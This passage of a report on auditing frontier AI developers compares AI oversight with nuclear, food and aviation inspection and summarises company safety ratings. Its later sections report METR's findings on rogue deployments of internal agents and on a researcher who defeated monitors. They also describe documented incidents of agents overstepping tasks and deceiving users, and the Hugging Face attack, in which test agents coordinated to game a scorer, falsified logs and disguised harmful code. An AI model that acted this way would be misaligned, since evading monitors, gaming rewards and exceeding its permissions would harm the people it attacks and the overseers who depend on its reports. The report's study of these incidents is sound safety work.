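The most detailed figures on inconsistent inspection come from nuclear power. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, compared violations across the NRC's four regions. Occupational Health & Safety's *Report Finds Inconsistency in U.S. Nuclear Plants' Safety* (2013) gives these rates:

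| Region | Reactors | Violations per reactor |
|---|---|---|
| West | 21 | 152.6 |
| Midwest | 24 | 131.2 |
| Northeast | 26 | 96.8 |
| Southeast | 33 | 57.1 |

From 2000 to 2012, reactors in the West averaged about 12 violations a year each, compared with about four in the Southeast. The gap didn't appear to reflect real differences in plant performance, according to an Associated Press report in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. All four regions belonged to one agency and used the same oversight programme.

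The disagreement was mostly over minor findings. CBS News reported that serious violations varied less by region, which is plausible because they go through more review. In a letter to Congress, the NRC (2013) cited the GAO's explanation that the differing findings had very low safety significance. But the GAO compared different plants, so it's unclear from its figures exactly how much of the gap came from the inspectors.

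According to the GAO, a later NRC analysis confirmed that the agency's regions applied some of the guidance differently. In 2015 the NRC gave inspectors new guidance and training on when a problem is "more than minor" and belongs in a report. The regions became more consistent afterwards, but in 2026 NRC staff still considered the rule open to "subjective interpretations". The training was given only once, and its effect was fading as inspectors left.

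The national totals also suggest that the rule affected the number of findings. NRC staff separated problems that inspectors noticed from "self-revealed" ones, which became obvious on their own, for instance when equipment failed. Over about 20 years, the number of self-revealed findings fell by between a quarter and a half. Findings by inspectors fell much more sharply between 2015 and 2020 and rose more steeply afterwards. This is partly because the pandemic disrupted inspections in 2020, but staff also say these findings depend more on how inspectors interpret the rule.

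The NRC's new solution is to record most problems only if they have had an "actual impact". An unplanned shutdown would count, but a fault that might make the plant less stable in future would not. Inspectors should find this rule easier to apply consistently, but the public will see fewer early warnings, and the staff paper concedes that outsiders may lose confidence in the programme as a result. Operators still have to correct minor problems.

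AI auditors should be wary of making their findings more consistent by reporting a weakness only after it has led to a failure. Under such a rule, an auditor would not report a weak barrier around a test environment until a model had broken through it.

Researchers can measure disagreement more directly by sending two inspectors to the same place. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, did this with food inspectors in Seattle and King County (*Does Peer Review Work?*, 2017). He randomly assigned half of them to work in pairs part of the time for about four months. Each pair visited restaurants together, assessed them separately and then discussed their differences. The two inspectors disagreed 60 per cent of the time. In their ordinary inspections, this group found 17 to 19 per cent more violations than the other inspectors, and their results seemed to vary less from person to person.

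Inspectors using a long-established checklist can still disagree about the same kitchen. The FDA tries to reduce this disagreement by testing inspectors against an experienced colleague, known as a "standard". An FDA form for these exercises records whether the candidate or the standard filled it in.

AI auditors could run the same exercise cheaply. Two of them could receive the same transcripts and decision records, mark the same 30 items independently, and publish how often they agreed. This would show which items need clearer wording before the results affect fines or releases.

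### Which AI items are already mature?

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compare AI with nine existing inspection systems, most of them American, including aircraft certification and financial auditing. They conclude that governance and security audits are already well established in other industries, which suggests that AI auditors can adapt existing methods for them.

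Several AI items have a close relative on an existing checklist:

| AI item | Closest existing item | What the auditor still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A dated test report for every model | Records showing that a supplier froze raw fish to kill parasites | A complete list of models |
| A written plan for responding to incidents | Written procedures for cleaning up vomit | Evidence that the plan works |
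| Staff know how to report a safety concern | Proof that a randomly chosen employee knows which symptoms to report | Very little |
| Logs of who can reach the model weights | Access controls at a nuclear plant | A standard for how strict the controls should be |
| Safeguards that withstand a skilled attacker | Mock attacks on a nuclear plant | An agreed description of the attacker |
| The model gives no real help with a weapon | None | An agreed threshold and outcome data |
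| The model behaves the same when nobody is testing it | None | A way to rule out that it recognises tests |

The first four rows concern people, documents and computer systems, which auditors in many fields already know how to examine. The item on incident plans is well established but superficial, since a restaurant can pass the equivalent item without the inspector seeing anyone clean a floor.

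Mock attacks on nuclear plants are an especially useful comparison because security staff face an opponent who adapts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has led these exercises, but *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that by 2028 plant operators will run them while the agency observes. Much AI testing works in a similar way, with developers attacking their own safeguards and outsiders reviewing the results. The NRC's example lends this arrangement some support, but an operator has less reason than a regulator to design an attack that the operator's own security might fail to stop.

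For security inspections more generally, the NRC now wants inspectors to assess a plant's overall security activities instead of going through "a list of discrete requirements", according to an NRC announcement, and it expects to use about half as many resources. The change makes some sense because a company can meet every requirement and still be vulnerable when several small weaknesses combine. But it will probably make results harder to compare, and comparability is one of the main reasons for having a checklist.

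The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withholds the details of security findings from the public so that they don't help an attacker, which gives AI developers a precedent for redacting audit reports. But the NRC publishes most of its other inspection results, so the precedent doesn't support keeping a company's whole audit secret.

A larger difference is how auditors treat a company's own statements. Food inspectors can't accept a cook's word about the temperature of the chicken, or pass a restaurant's handling of sick employees only because the manager answers hypothetical questions well. METR, by contrast, took OpenAI's word that nobody had suppressed a model's capabilities. An auditor with access to training records could bring this item closer to the food inspector's standard.

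### The case for copying safety-critical industries

*Certified Safe* argues that frontier AI is well suited to approval before use. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so a regulator would have few to examine. These companies develop models in similar stages, and a regulator could step in at each one. They also know far more about the risks than the government or the public does, so it is reasonable to make them show that their models are safe instead of waiting for outsiders to prove that they are dangerous.

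The immaturity of AI testing isn't a sufficient reason to delay all requirements, since the FDA did not begin with its present powers or methods. After the 1937 poisonings, Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but gave the FDA only 60 days to reject it. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required trials of effectiveness.

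*Certified Safe* also cites aviation's safety record. When it was published, American commercial aviation had had only two deaths since 2010. Since then, a collision between an airliner and an army helicopter over Washington in January 2025 has killed 67 people. The figure also leaves out two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an aircraft the FAA had certified, which killed 346 people on foreign airlines in 2018 and 2019. Flying is still very safe, but certification is only one of several reasons for this and can fail badly.

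Stein and colleagues found that, in the industries they studied, public bodies did more of the inspection work when the information was sensitive, claims were expensive to verify, and the risks were uncertain or could hurt outsiders. All of these conditions apply to frontier AI. They therefore want government bodies to take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, while private auditors handle governance and security under public supervision. A regulator might need hundreds of employees. They describe how these industries divide the work but did not measure which arrangement prevents the most harm.

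Government employees inspect restaurants, drug factories and nuclear plants, but under the Illinois law and the White House accord, AI companies choose their own auditors. AI policy so far therefore resembles financial auditing more than the inspection of dangerous industries.

Cost is a weaker objection to intensive inspection than it may seem. If the six people from Apollo Research work full time during their four months at OpenAI, they will spend roughly 4,000 hours there, about twice the hours of routine inspection a nuclear site received each year before the recent cut. The comparison is rough because the NRC counts only direct inspection.

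### The case that AI is too different

Critics of the comparison argue that AI changes too fast for a fixed list. When NRC staff reviewed their programme after 25 years, they found that its seven areas and the basic subjects of inspection were still valid. AI tests become outdated much sooner. *Certified Safe* gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models. A leading model from before 2020 scored 32.4 per cent, when guessing would give 25 per cent. By 2024 the best score was 90 per cent, about the same as human experts. Once every new model passes a test, auditors can no longer use it to judge which model is more dangerous.

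The NRC also has far more experience. It could compare its inspections with decades of data from about 100 reactors, and it found that unplanned shutdowns since 2020 have occurred at roughly half the rate of the programme's first five years. A handful of AI developers, each releasing new models every few months, won't build up a comparable record for a long time.

An AI developer can also benefit from a model before it is certified by using it inside the company, whereas an aircraft manufacturer can't earn much from a passenger jet that nobody is allowed to fly. *Certified Safe* lists this problem among the main challenges for its proposal and proposes requiring permission before training begins. A certificate required only for release would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach.

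*Certified Safe* also concedes that regulators would have to write a complete and specific list of what makes a model safe to release, and that evaluators would need a reliable experiment for each requirement. The FAA already has equivalents for aircraft. Without such a list and experiments, an AI certificate could give the public more confidence than the evidence justifies.

The speed of AI development is a strong argument against fixed tests of what models can do, but a much weaker one against fixing the rest of the checklist. A new model doesn't change how an auditor compares two dates, checks who can access the weights or interviews a randomly chosen employee. Lawmakers could therefore set these items now and keep the tests of dangerous capabilities in a separate document that experts update. The FDA does something similar with its Food Code, which it has recently reissued every four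 or five years with a supplement in between. Evaluators would have to replace AI tests much more often, perhaps several times a year, and none of the four industries offers an example of how to do that.

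## What have routine assessments of AI developers found?

Most routine assessments of AI developers have rated public documents and mainly found missing or vague commitments. A few assessors have also examined internal models, records and monitoring. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), AI agents inside four leading companies could plausibly have started to run without permission on a small scale, but could not have made these operations highly robust against efforts to stop them. No auditor appears to have published a full audit of a frontier developer against fixed criteria by December 2026.

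### What companies promise

SaferAI, a non-profit based in France, rates companies' safety frameworks. For its December 2025 rating, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight:

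- identifying risks;
- analysing them and deciding how much risk is acceptable;
- treating them with safeguards;
- governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

Each criterion gets a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. Zero means the framework doesn't mention the subject, and 100 means it meets the highest possible standard. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". One criterion is whether the company describes the harm it will not accept. Meta scored 75 per cent because its framework lists specific outcomes to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent because its framework refers to "severe harm" without defining it.

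| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
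| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

All twelve frameworks shared some gaps. No company scored above 10 per cent on having a process to discover new kinds of risk, or on setting measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attacks that may get through. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

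The median score was 18 per cent. The criteria are deliberately more demanding than current industry practice, so this doesn't mean that a typical company does 18 per cent of what safety requires. It may be fairer to compare the median with 54 per cent, the score Stelling and colleagues calculated for a company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. The gap is widest in governance, where the median is 20 per cent and such a company would score 75. Companies could probably close this gap fastest, since other industries have long used risk officers, board committees and auditors.

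Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better for helping a company improve than for holding it to account. Their vague wording often makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept a commitment. This will make the work difficult for auditors in Illinois, who will have to check companies largely against these documents.

### Promises to be audited

Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50 per cent, because its framework is subject to the company's general internal audit. It is unclear whether Microsoft's auditors would examine AI risks and safeguards or only whether staff followed procedure.

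The frameworks contain more about external audits:

- **G42** (90 per cent), a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, promises annual external audits of whether it follows its framework.
- **Anthropic** (75 per cent) promises a third-party compliance review about once a year.
- **OpenAI** (50 per cent) requires outside checks of its security controls and safeguards, but doesn't promise an audit of whether it follows its framework.
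- **Cohere** (25 per cent) refers to outside security testing.
- **Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI** (10 per cent each) mention outside expertise or review but make no firm commitment to an audit.

Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. The framework's promise of an annual audit is explicit enough that another rater would probably score it highly too. G42's third place overall deserves more caution, because it depends on dozens of less clear-cut judgements.

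In the version of Anthropic's promise that Stelling and colleagues rated, the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so Anthropic could pass it with tests too weak to detect a dangerous capability. G42's audits have a similar limit because they also verify compliance.

### Grades for conduct as well as promises

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. "Existential safety" means a company's preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

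The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026 from company documents, research papers, test results and press reports. They also sent each company a survey of 35 questions, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged those results to get each company's overall grade.

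| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

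Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, OpenAI had fallen from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, while Meta had risen from D to D+.

The wider evidence sometimes let the graders compare a company's policy with its conduct. Meta's whistleblowing policy, for example, scored reasonably well, but the institute found that Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism of the company.

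The institute still depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. It acknowledges that it can't verify their claims independently and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It could not assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because companies rarely publish this. It also treats safety test results as a minimum estimate of current harms, since the tests don't capture problems like self-harm linked to chatbots.

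### How much do the ratings depend on the raters?

SaferAI's ratings of Google DeepMind and Meta show how a change of method can alter a ranking. DeepMind had twice Meta's score in October 2024, but Meta had overtaken it by July 2025, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported. DeepMind objected that the rating didn't account for all its safety efforts.

The objection has some merit. Stelling and colleagues explain that SaferAI's first round covered all public documents, including research papers, whereas the later rating covers only the frameworks. Their reason is that a paper may describe a single experiment, while a framework is a lasting commitment. That choice is defensible, but it makes it hard to tell how much of Meta's rise came from changes at Meta rather than the change in method. AI Lab Watch, a separate rating that counts broader evidence,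 gave DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

Meta's lead over DeepMind in the December 2025 rating is also very small. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising a company's score on one criterion from 25 to 50 per cent would add about 0.4 percentage points to its total. Two or three such changes would be enough for DeepMind to catch up with Meta. SaferAI had several researchers review the scores for consistency. It also publishes quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can see which judgements they would change.

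The Future of Life Institute is less open about its graders' judgements. It let graders decide how much weight to give each indicator, and it keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C is the average of several Cs or of an A and an F. Some indicators measure cooperation or policy views more than safety practice. One records whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and another whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

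Anthropic and OpenAI come first and second in both ratings, but this agreement would be stronger evidence if the ratings were fully independent. The institute's own panel graded the safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and underlying evidence. Both ratings put Anthropic's safety framework first, but SaferAI's score of 34 per cent gives a much worse impression than the institute's B-. The frameworks had changed between the two ratings, but much of the difference probably comes from the standard each rater applied.

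Large gaps between companies' grades are more reliable than small ones. For example, Mistral's best grade in any of the six areas is a D-, so its overall grade could not be higher than a D- however the areas were weighted.

### When a company rewrites its framework

The December scores are partly out of date. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after SaferAI finished its assessment, and other companies have also made changes.

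Promises to pause development are the clearest example. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI shared the highest score on this criterion, 50 per cent. The Future of Life Institute reported that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger threshold. Some had made a pause depend on what competitors do. The older frameworks contained precedents for this. Stelling and colleagues found clauses that let OpenAI and Anthropic consider competitors' practices when judging their own safeguards.

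Some changes weakened commitments, but DeepMind also expanded its coverage of manipulation, misaligned models and the internal use of AI, and Meta added detail on how it identifies risks. Stelling and colleagues want companies to publish a log of changes with reasons, because outsiders can't otherwise tell a sensible adjustment from a weaker commitment.

A document rating can be more useful than a compliance audit when a company deletes a promise it was about to break. An auditor who checks only the current framework will miss the deletion and find one fewer failure, but a rater who compares the old and new versions will notice the change.

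Outsiders can also check whether a company has published what it promised to. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including on the loss of control over AI. The group could check for published assessments without access to the company, but it would have needed access to find out whether OpenAI had done the assessments and kept them private.

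### Checking a company's own argument

METR has also reviewed reports in which Anthropic argues that the risk from its models is low. In March 2026, it reviewed an unredacted copy of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). In May, it reviewed a section of another report, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (METR, 2026).

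METR concluded in its original May review that the report did not adequately support this claim. This does not mean that the risk was high, since the claim could be true even if the published case for it was poor.

A rater could record that Anthropic had published a risk report, but judging whether its argument is sound often requires the underlying evidence. Anthropic relied substantially on internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of faster progress and a survey of how staff used its models. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's report only summarised the results. Anthropic had shared some of the underlying evidence with METR as part of other work. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the report.

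### Inside four companies

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, 2026. It wanted to know whether AI agents that the companies used internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR calls the exercise a pilot and describes the process as follows:

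1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem.
2. Each company supplied non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. The companies approved which non-public details METR could disclose.
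5. METR wrote a public report on all four, which it released in May.

METR assessed companies rather than individual models, and didn't tie the timing to a product launch. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, but they could withdraw without public notice or have details about themselves removed.

METR organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. "Motive" refers to whether a model might attempt harmful actions, whatever the reason. The table draws on METR's report and its June 2026 progress report.

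| | Question | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Means** | What harmful actions could agents take? | Six sets of standard tests, eight open-ended tasks and companies' accounts of how they used agents | Agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks if progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. |
| **Motive** | Might agents attempt harmful actions? | Past incidents, incentives in training and companies' own attempts to provoke misbehaviour | Agents routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to complete hard tasks, or to appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. |
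| **Opportunity** | Could an attempt succeed despite safeguards? | Details of monitoring and model design, tests of models without written reasoning and an exercise inside Anthropic | Monitoring caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but it varied in quality and could fail against a capable opponent. |

METR's reasoning about opportunity depends on a limitation of current models. The most capable models at all four companies needed long chains of reasoning for hard tasks and could not carry them out without writing them down. A monitor that reads this text therefore has a good chance of noticing a harmful plan. But a company could weaken this safeguard by training a model to produce reasoning that merely looks understandable. The companies said they had not done this intentionally, and METR counted their statements as evidence.

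The exercise inside Anthropic tested the monitoring more directly. A METR researcher worked there for several weeks with access to internal systems and played the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher defeated the existing monitors with modest effort, but METR believes the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A current model would have to do this planning in its written reasoning, so METR thinks the monitors would be very hard for it to defeat.

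METR concluded that agents in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

This conclusion is a judgement, and a second assessor with the same evidence might put it differently. "Plausibly" has no fixed probability. But the conclusion separates several levels of danger, so it is more informative than a single verdict of "low risk", and it identifies the weaknesses that kept the risk down. If agents become much better at stealth, for example, the companies will know that one reason for reassurance no longer holds.

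### The 44 incidents

As evidence about motive, METR collected cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 so far:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of the models that companies shared | 18 |
| Anthropic's published documents on three models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies in the assessment, which shared them anonymously | 2 |

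METR grades each incident on two scales. "Overreach" measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, for instance by breaking out of a restricted test environment. "Deception" covers the steps it took to avoid detection, such as lying to the user. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR believes routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents if the companies had used it.

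This is only partly reassuring, because the list can contain only incidents that someone noticed. An agent that did erase its traces might not appear on it. METR says it can't rule out much more severe cases that companies failed to catch or did not report.

The list is also a poor guide to which company's models misbehave most. Of the 24 incidents from public sources, 21 came from Anthropic's documents, three from OpenAI's, and none from Google's or Meta's. METR included a public incident only if someone had described it in enough detail, so a company that publishes more will have more incidents on the list. METR chose the 18 cases from its own tests because it considered them the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating.

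Another weakness of the severity scores is that METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the incidents within each tier, and seven of those incidents came from Anthropic's document about the same model. METR publishes the grading instructions and the scores, so other researchers can repeat the ranking with a different grader.

A more complete list would require better records from the companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants them to log such incidents systematically.

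### Later work inside OpenAI and Anthropic

The safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review from July 21 to August 11, 2026. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and examined the system OpenAI used to monitor its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that could have left many of an agent's actions unmonitored.

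OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The company said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

In November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that test scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

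Employees who used the company's most capable internal model said that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The 12 and 1.9 figures measure different things, since a person can do one task much faster without speeding up the whole company. But the gap is still a good reason not to rely on staff surveys alone, because METR collected the productivity figures through informal polls and interviews, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

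Outsiders would have struggled to reach METR's estimate because it relies partly on models that Anthropic had not released. METR learned of three such models that finished training between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi argues that someone who looked only at public models could still have made a case that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump with Anthropic's Mythos model. He also quotes METR's statement that the published version omits some of the findings that most affected its conclusions about risk.

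### What can each method see?

SaferAI and METR both examined how companies supervise their internal AI agents, so their methods can be compared. For SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues searched the frameworks for measures against loss of control, and the median score was 6 per cent. This shows that most companies have promised very little, but not whether anyone is monitoring the agents. METR found that companies did monitor them, and that the monitors caught real misbehaviour but had weaknesses, none of which the frameworks would have revealed.

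Audits with inside access can also leave out things that are obvious from documents. METR asked about a single risk, so its report has little bearing on biological weapons or the treatment of whistleblowers. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, so the report is less useful to a regulator who wants to know whose monitoring is worst. SaferAI's raters, by contrast, could see from the frameworks that only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in detail, and that OpenAI's leaders could make decisions without their safety advisory group.

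Document ratings are also easier to check, because anyone can read a framework and judge whether a quotation justifies the score. Very few people could repeat METR's work, which requires the companies' permission.

A company that lets in no outside assessors will have no findings from inside against it, so a long list of such findings isn't a sign that a company is unusually unsafe. Anthropic, for example, leads both ratings, but it has also let METR examine it repeatedly, and METR has criticized the company's monitoring and one of its risk arguments.

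### Has anyone published a full audit?

No full audit of a frontier developer was publicly known as of December 2026. Each of the main assessments lacks something an audit requires.

| Assessment | Non-public evidence | Fixed criteria for the company | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's ratings | None | 65 criteria with fixed weights | All scores and reasons |
| AI Safety Index | None beyond survey answers, which the institute publishes | 37 indicators without fixed weights | Evidence and average grades |
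| Frontier Risk Report | Extensive | None that a company could pass or fail | A report on all four companies, with some details removed |
| METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI | Extensive | None published | A broad summary |

METR has inside evidence that the raters lack, but no agreed criteria. An auditor could combine the raters' criteria with METR's kind of evidence, for example by taking the clearest promises from a framework and checking them against the records that METR was able to request.

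G42 has promised annual external audits, and Anthropic has promised compliance reviews roughly once a year. Both would compare the company's conduct with its own framework. We found no published report of either. The companies may have commissioned reviews and kept the results private, and we could easily have missed a short notice on a company website.

METR said it tentatively planned to repeat the four-company assessment in late 2026. Its *Featured Research* list, whose latest dated entry is from September 22, 2026, includes no second Frontier Risk Report. The November investigation of Anthropic went deeper than the first report on one question but covered only one company, so it was not a repeat.

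More results should come from the agreements that OpenAI signed with four assessors in November. ITPro reports that METR will carry out two assessments, on alignment and monitoring, focused on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

The fourth assessor, Apollo Research, is already in dispute with OpenAI about access. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo will find it hard to draw conclusions about OpenAI's models in general.

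## What have investigations after incidents found?

Outside investigators have established in some detail what OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but not why OpenAI failed to contain them. The attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it found that its models had also broken into real organisations' systems during tests. METR has agreed to investigate those cases but does not appear to have published any results yet.

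### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use only that weakness to obtain a secret string of text called a flag. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be attacked in the intended way, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

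Three outside researchers later spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the sequence of events (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, took part under contract to METR.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
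| June 26 | Agents gain administrator access to an internal software store, where they are already leaving each other messages |
| July 4–6 | Heavy traffic from agents causes an outage. OpenAI investigates, pauses some tests and replaces the store |
| July 7 | OpenAI approves a restart, and the ExploitGym runs begin |
| July 8 | An agent with an impossible task starts a new message board |
| July 10 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the internet |
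| July 11 | Hundreds of agents join the attack and get into Hugging Face's servers |
| July 12 | Many agents stop running at the same moment, including the main coordinators |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. So many agents ended at the same time on July 12 that the investigators think an outside process probably stopped them.

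### Seven questions and 1,300 transcripts

On July 29, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them or only testing them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
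7. Did ExploitGym itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. It also set the period as June 26 to July 13, although nearly all the data came from July 7 or later.

The work was originally planned to take two days. The team began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a selection can show how an attack worked but not how common any behaviour was. OpenAI invited the team back twice, and for the third visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen only because the agent had used the main message board between July 7 and July 13. The two sets overlap and together contain about 1,300 transcripts, all with the agents' unedited written reasoning. The team also had about 1.2 million entries copied from the message board, most of them fragments of files, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

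To check whether transcripts were missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. This check is worth copying for any auditor who relies on evidence selected by a company. It isn't fully independent, though, because OpenAI also supplied the copy of the board.

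### What the agents did

About 1,200 agents used the message board, where they sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Those 700 were a small fraction of the agents OpenAI launched, but most agents never found the board. Of the 533 agents active on it while the attack was growing, more than 90 per cent took part.

Early reports, including one by The Decoder, described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the most common motive was to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, so that agents could trick it. "Motive" here means the purpose an agent gave in its written reasoning. An AI model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

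| Purpose mentioned | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for around 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or records were the main motive for roughly 30 per cent. The investigators say these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and they did not have time to check the classifications carefully, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

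The agents did not need the attack even to cheat. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to work out the flags. They had read a research paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

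More than 7 per cent of the transcripts, at least 96, contained false records, where an agent had deliberately made the log show something other than a command's true output. The false records that the investigators found were all small trials and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out that they had missed subtler ones.

Agents that wrote about falsifying records said they meant to deceive the scorer, not people. They often wrote about getting past automatic security checks, and rarely about hiding from humans. But some did mislead people. One agent submitted harmful code to Hugging Face with a description that made it look like routine diagnostics.

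Many agents also wrote that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulation. These doubts rarely limited what the agents did. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

### What lay outside the investigation

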